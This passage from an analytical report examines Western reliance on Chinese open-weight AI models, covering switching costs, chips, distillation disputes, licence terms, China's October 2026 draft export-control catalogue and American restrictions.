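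The work of switching models grows with the amount of training a company has added. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, it would have to fine-tune a new model to write its summaries and test it on old cases, though it would still have its own data. Anysphere would have to repeat most of the training behind Composer 2 on another base model or make its own, and it is doing something close to the latter. In June 2026 its chief executive announced a model of more than 1.5 trillion parameters, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI on over 100,000 processors rather than built on Kimi, according to several internet users cited in Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026).

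Few companies could follow that route. Anysphere had help from SpaceX, which agreed to buy it for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. Even so, Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that by November Anysphere had told the committees only that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

The Huawei programme was expensive because small carriers could not afford to replace working equipment themselves. No comparable estimate exists for replacing Chinese models, but the companies that use them would bear most of the cost. They could switch to American closed models, which can do nearly all of the same work at a higher price. A sudden ban would therefore be more likely to raise their bills than to stop their services, except where a company has built its own model on Chinese weights.

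### Adoption outside the United States

Singapore's case resembles Anysphere's, but with a smaller budget. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages and dialects, but it continued to offer a Gemma version. A government that wanted to avoid depending on either the United States or China could reasonably do the same.

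Country-level figures show a different pattern. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and found usage in Africa two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern is plausible because American companies do not offer their chatbots in several of these countries and DeepSeek's is free.

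Much of this use probably goes through DeepSeek's own app, for which the company supplies the model, the servers and the application. A student in Minsk who uses it for homework help is using a mostly Chinese stack, unlike Singapore's researchers, who took the weights and added their own training.

### The chips beneath the models

Chinese developers also train their models on American chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it made R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors. Nvidia had designed the H800 with slower connections between chips so that it would comply with American export rules, which it did until Washington tightened them in late 2023. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had trained models on advanced Nvidia systems that it was not authorised to obtain. If he is right, at least one Chinese laboratory still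 values Nvidia chips enough to break the rules to use them.

Training is the hardest layer to move to Chinese hardware because thousands of chips must work together for weeks with few failures. Serving a finished model is less demanding. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training, while still working to run the model on Ascend.

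When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei supported it on its Ascend chips from the first day. DeepSeek published code for Nvidia's chips at the same time, so in this case adapting a model to Huawei hardware did not prevent others from using it.

On May 28, 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that America wins when models like DeepSeek and Qwen run best on American infrastructure. The reasoning is that developers optimise for the hardware they have, so if export controls leave Chinese laboratories with only Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those chips. Every country that adopts the models will then have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware.

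Nvidia had just taken a $4.5 billion charge because of new limits on sales to China, so Huang was also defending the company's revenue. His argument is still serious, but it depends on a large difference in performance. As long as Nvidia and AMD adapt Chinese models to their own processors, a customer in Singapore or California has little reason to buy Huawei chips just to run Qwen. A customer who buys the model, chips and cloud as one package has more reason to do so.

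As well as chips, American companies sell Chinese laboratories labelled training data, earning about $500 million a year from it, according to a *Forbes* report that the House committees cite without confirming the figure. Labelled data includes questions with answers that people have written or checked, and laboratories use it to teach models particular skills.

### Distillation in both directions

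The dispute over distillation intensified in July 2026. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, and six days later Kratsios accused the company of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable through an internal platform made for the purpose. Moonshot denied this through Chinese media. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, argued that K3 came out only about two weeks after the model it supposedly copied. Two weeks is too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training. Anthropic has said that Chinese laboratories distil its models, but it has not linked its findings to K3.

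A joint advisory in September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA extended the accusation to six leading Chinese developers. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies are better placed than outsiders to trace fraudulent accounts, but it is harder to establish how much of a model's ability came from the collected answers rather than its maker's own work.

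No court has tested whether distillation is illegal. A developer could sue over copyright, trade secrets or broken terms of service, but ComplexDiscovery notes that each legal theory has problems. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, points out that AI companies have themselves long defended learning from others' work as fair use. In their letter to DoorDash, the House chairmen concede that unauthorised distillation does not by itself show that a model contains malicious code or compromised weights.

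Western laboratories also train on the outputs of Chinese models, usually openly. In 2025 Nvidia used answers from DeepSeek's R1 to teach reasoning to its Llama-Nemotron models, and published much of the training data. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows this, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to build a competing model. An American company that wants to distil a strong model without asking permission may therefore face less legal risk with a Chinese one.

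## Developers' aims, licences and government controls

A model's licence covers only the version it is released with. For later versions, users depend on what the laboratory wants and what the two governments allow. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has explained the company's aims in two interviews with 暗涌Waves, a publication of the Chinese technology news company 36Kr. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said that the hedge fund High-Flyer had created DeepSeek as a separate company because large models had no direct connection with finance.

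In the second interview, from July 2024 and translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer asks how a company can protect itself if it publishes its innovations. Liang replies that "moats created by closed source are temporary", since even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He says DeepSeek's protection is its team and the know-how that the team builds up. In his view, DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing and earns the respect of other researchers, so publishing is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

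Liang expected DeepSeek to gain from releasing its weights, because other companies would build products on its models and leave it free to work towards artificial general intelligence. The releases also had a national aim. Liang credited Nvidia's lead to the whole Western technical community and thought many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked such a community. An ecosystem around Chinese models could supply one. The free weights that an American developer runs on Nvidia processors may therefore also help Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

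Asked whether DeepSeek would follow OpenAI and Mistral from open to closed models, Liang answered, "We will not change to closed source." That was an easy promise for a little-known company backed by a hedge fund, but DeepSeek has kept it since becoming famous. Its licences have also become looser. V3's licence listed forbidden uses when the model came out in December 2024, but DeepSeek released R1 a month later under the MIT License, which has no such list. DeepSeek also published the full weights of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, under the MIT License, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026).

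Two things could still lead DeepSeek to stop releasing its models openly. The first is pressure from investors. In 2024 Liang had no short-term plans to raise money and considered the American chip restrictions the real problem, but in 2026 DeepSeek turned to outside investors, who may be less patient than the founder's own fund. The second is taking the lead over its competitors. The argument that moats are temporary suits a laboratory that is trying to catch up, but a leading laboratory gives away more when it publishes, and DeepSeek has not yet had to decide whether to publish from that position.

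### Licences with conditions for large users

Other Chinese laboratories have started to charge or check their largest users. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT License with one added condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. MiniMax released its M1 model that year under Apache 2.0. The ordinary free terms for the two companies' 2026 models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, apply only below certain revenue thresholds. Z.ai requires the largest users of GLM-5.3 to go through a security review. Many Qwen models still come under Apache 2.0.

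These changes matter to a company the size of Airbnb and to the American hosts that sell access to Chinese models, but would hardly affect a small travel company. Under the MIT License, a host can earn money from a model for years without paying its developer. AI Proem lists other ways for open-weight laboratories to earn money, including their own APIs, access to base models and help with further training, but their APIs compete with every host that has downloaded the same files. Z.ai and MiniMax have also had public shareholders since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. More licence conditions of this kind therefore seem likely.

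Alibaba, by contrast, has published many models but held back the best. It offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its largest models of 2025, only as online services. That may be changing, since 荣 refers to an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with more than 2 trillion parameters. If Alibaba has published that version on normal terms, it is now more open with its top models than it was a year ago.

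Under the new conditions, a company above Moonshot's threshold has to deal with the model's maker, which a company using a model under the MIT License never has to do. The American and Chinese governments can each forbid a contract between an American business and a Chinese laboratory, and that risk may matter more than the fees.

### From closed meetings to a draft rule in Beijing

Until 2026, Chinese laboratories largely decided for themselves whether to publish weights. In June, China's commerce ministry began meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The limits might cover both open and closed models, but perhaps only future releases, according to people familiar with the talks cited in the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed treating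 leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund Chinese start-ups.

A group of legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in May. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, while more advanced models would face a security review and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* concluded in July that Chinese open models were not about to disappear, but that developers who build on them should stop counting on every future release.

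The draft rule that followed on October 16 was milder than the experts' proposal. In Announcement No. 48, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Under the draft, a company may not export a banned technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one.

A large model's core technology falls into the restricted class if it meets any one of three tests, as 荣 sets them out:

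- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a leading global level, meaning in the top ten.

The tests catch different models. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Chinese laboratories have become good at building large models that need relatively little computing to train, because the models use only a small part of their parameters for each answer. Such models can fall under the parameter test even when they do not fall under the computing test. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is one example.

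The top-ten test could become the most important over time. Laboratories will eventually exceed any fixed size limit, and the ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue. But the standard for the top ten rises as models improve, so the best Chinese models would remain restricted for as long as they compete with the best in the world. The choice of ranking will matter a great deal because different models lead on different benchmarks.

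Most of the Chinese models in use abroad, from the small Qwen models to Kimi K2.5, fall below the first two thresholds.

The draft also restricts exports based on training data, regardless of a model's size. It bans the export of models trained on "core data", a category in China's data law that concerns national security and the foundations of the economy. It restricts the export of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category in the same law.

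### How the draft treats different routes abroad

The consequences for foreign users depend more on how a model reaches those users than on these thresholds. The commerce ministry described the cases in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| Route to foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of a restricted model | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the developer applies |
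| API, website, app or light version on a user's device | Does not count as a technology export |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Restricted, unpublished model on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary export licence |

These rules change nothing for the Californian travel company, which can keep its copy of Qwen and download the next one if Alibaba publishes it. The draft affects closed models most. 荣 cites Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters but no public weights. If a bank in Frankfurt wanted ERNIE on its own machines, Baidu would need a licence, which Beijing could refuse. Baidu could offer the bank the model through an API without a licence, or from a Baidu cloud abroad with an automatic one. The rules thus favour running closed models on Chinese servers, while open models can run anywhere.

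The draft list also covers technology for designing AI processors and connecting them in large clusters, but the ministry says it does not cover products made with listed AI technology. So Huawei could still sell its chips to a foreign data centre but would need permission to share how it designs them.

Even with automatic licensing, officials would see each restricted model before its release and could delay the next approval or reclassify the technology. Beijing has so far chosen not to use this power against open releases. The reason may lie in three priorities that Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium discusses on the Trivium China Podcast: competitive models, security and control. Free weights have helped Chinese laboratories compete abroad, so blocking them would sacrifice competitiveness for security and control.

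### The registration duty

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16. Companies must now register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which may be hard because one test is a place in the world's top ten.

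An open licence permits use by everyone, including foreigners, which is presumably why DeepSeek and MiniMax registered. Six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* reported that both companies had registered smoothly and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. The account belongs to China's state broadcaster and was responding to fears that China was closing off its AI, so it had good reason to emphasise positive news. Registration is also less demanding than obtaining a licence under the final rules. Still, two leading developers registered within a week, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) shows that Z.ai's newest weights were available for download at the same time.

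Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had changed the technical limits since an earlier draft and had taken up many of the companies' concerns. Companies now want clearer guidance on how to apply the rules. Public comments closed on November 15, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December. The registration duty continues until one takes effect.

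The draft is less neutral between countries than its defenders suggest. 玉渊谭天 criticises the United States for sorting countries into camps, and the ministry says the revision targets no country, but the ministry also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. If many poorer countries join and the United States stays out, those countries will get Chinese AI technology on better terms.

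Beijing has been much stricter about foreign takeovers of AI companies than about foreign use of their model weights. Manus, an AI-agent start-up, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to a sale to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planner ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. American companies may therefore be unable to buy a Chinese laboratory even when they can build on its published work.

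### Washington's measures

American bans on Chinese models mostly apply to government use. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices, and Australia and Taiwan imposed similar bans on their own agencies. The defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. None of these measures prevents a private company from running Qwen in its own product. The joint advisory on distillation in September 2026 does not either, because advisories have no legal force.

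The administration has considered stronger measures. Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading its weights. After the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Full blocking sanctions would forbid Americans to do business with a sanctioned laboratory, but the main sanctions law exempts imports of "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would count model weights among them.

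The new licence terms could hurt the developers that set them. Moonshot's terms bring in money but also make its models easier to cut off with sanctions. If sanctions made an agreement with Moonshot illegal, a large American company that needs one to use Kimi K3 could not legally use the model, whereas a user of DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs no agreement with DeepSeek.

The Commerce Department has a broader power over technology from countries it considers adversaries, and used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try the same with Chinese models. But unlike model weights, Kaspersky's software needed constant updates, so cutting them off made existing copies much less useful.

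Washington's most drastic restriction on access to AI so far has been the June order that led Anthropic to disable two Claude models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos, a model for cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times. A foreign business that lost access overnight has a good reason to keep at least one model on its own servers, and most of the strongest models it could run there are Chinese. It is less clear whether many businesses have done this. Chinese models were already gaining on OpenRouter long before June, so their lead there in July is poor evidence that the order had an effect.

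The American order stopped people from using a model that stayed on its maker's servers, while the Chinese draft regulates the transfer of the model itself and leaves remote use alone. Both governments have treated published weights as a separate case. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Chinese draft, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May.

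### What controls on published weights can reach

A practical reason for these exemptions is that nobody can recall published weights. Hugging Face could delete the original page under a government order, but other platforms and private users would still have the files. The laboratory cannot easily withdraw its permission either. Apache 2.0's copyright licence is irrevocable. The MIT License does not mention revocation, but lawyers generally expect its permission to last.

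A US ban on commercial use of Chinese models would still affect organisations that obey the law and have something to lose. Airbnb would remove Qwen, and Amazon and Microsoft would stop hosting it. A hobbyist could ignore the ban with little risk, and the ban would not apply to a company in Jakarta unless it relied on an American cloud service. The ban would therefore break up mixed products like Airbnb's assistant but do much less to reduce use of the weights elsewhere.

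Controls on future releases can have more effect, because existing models become outdated. How quickly this matters depends on the task. A model that summarises support calls can remain useful for years, because the calls do not become much harder. But a company still coding with R1, released in January 2025, would now be competing with rivals whose models can work through long programming tasks by themselves. If Beijing or the laboratories stopped the release of new open models, users like Airbnb would have plenty of time to find a replacement, while users like Anysphere would have little.

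Outsiders can slow this ageing by training the old weights further, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. Further training can add skills and newer knowledge, but the base model's original training limits how much it can improve the model. Recent American open models have made the threat of Chinese developers ending their open releases less serious than it was a year ago. But anyone who switched to an American model would face a similar risk, because licences don't oblige Amazon to publish a successor to Ergo or Alibaba to publish the next Qwen.
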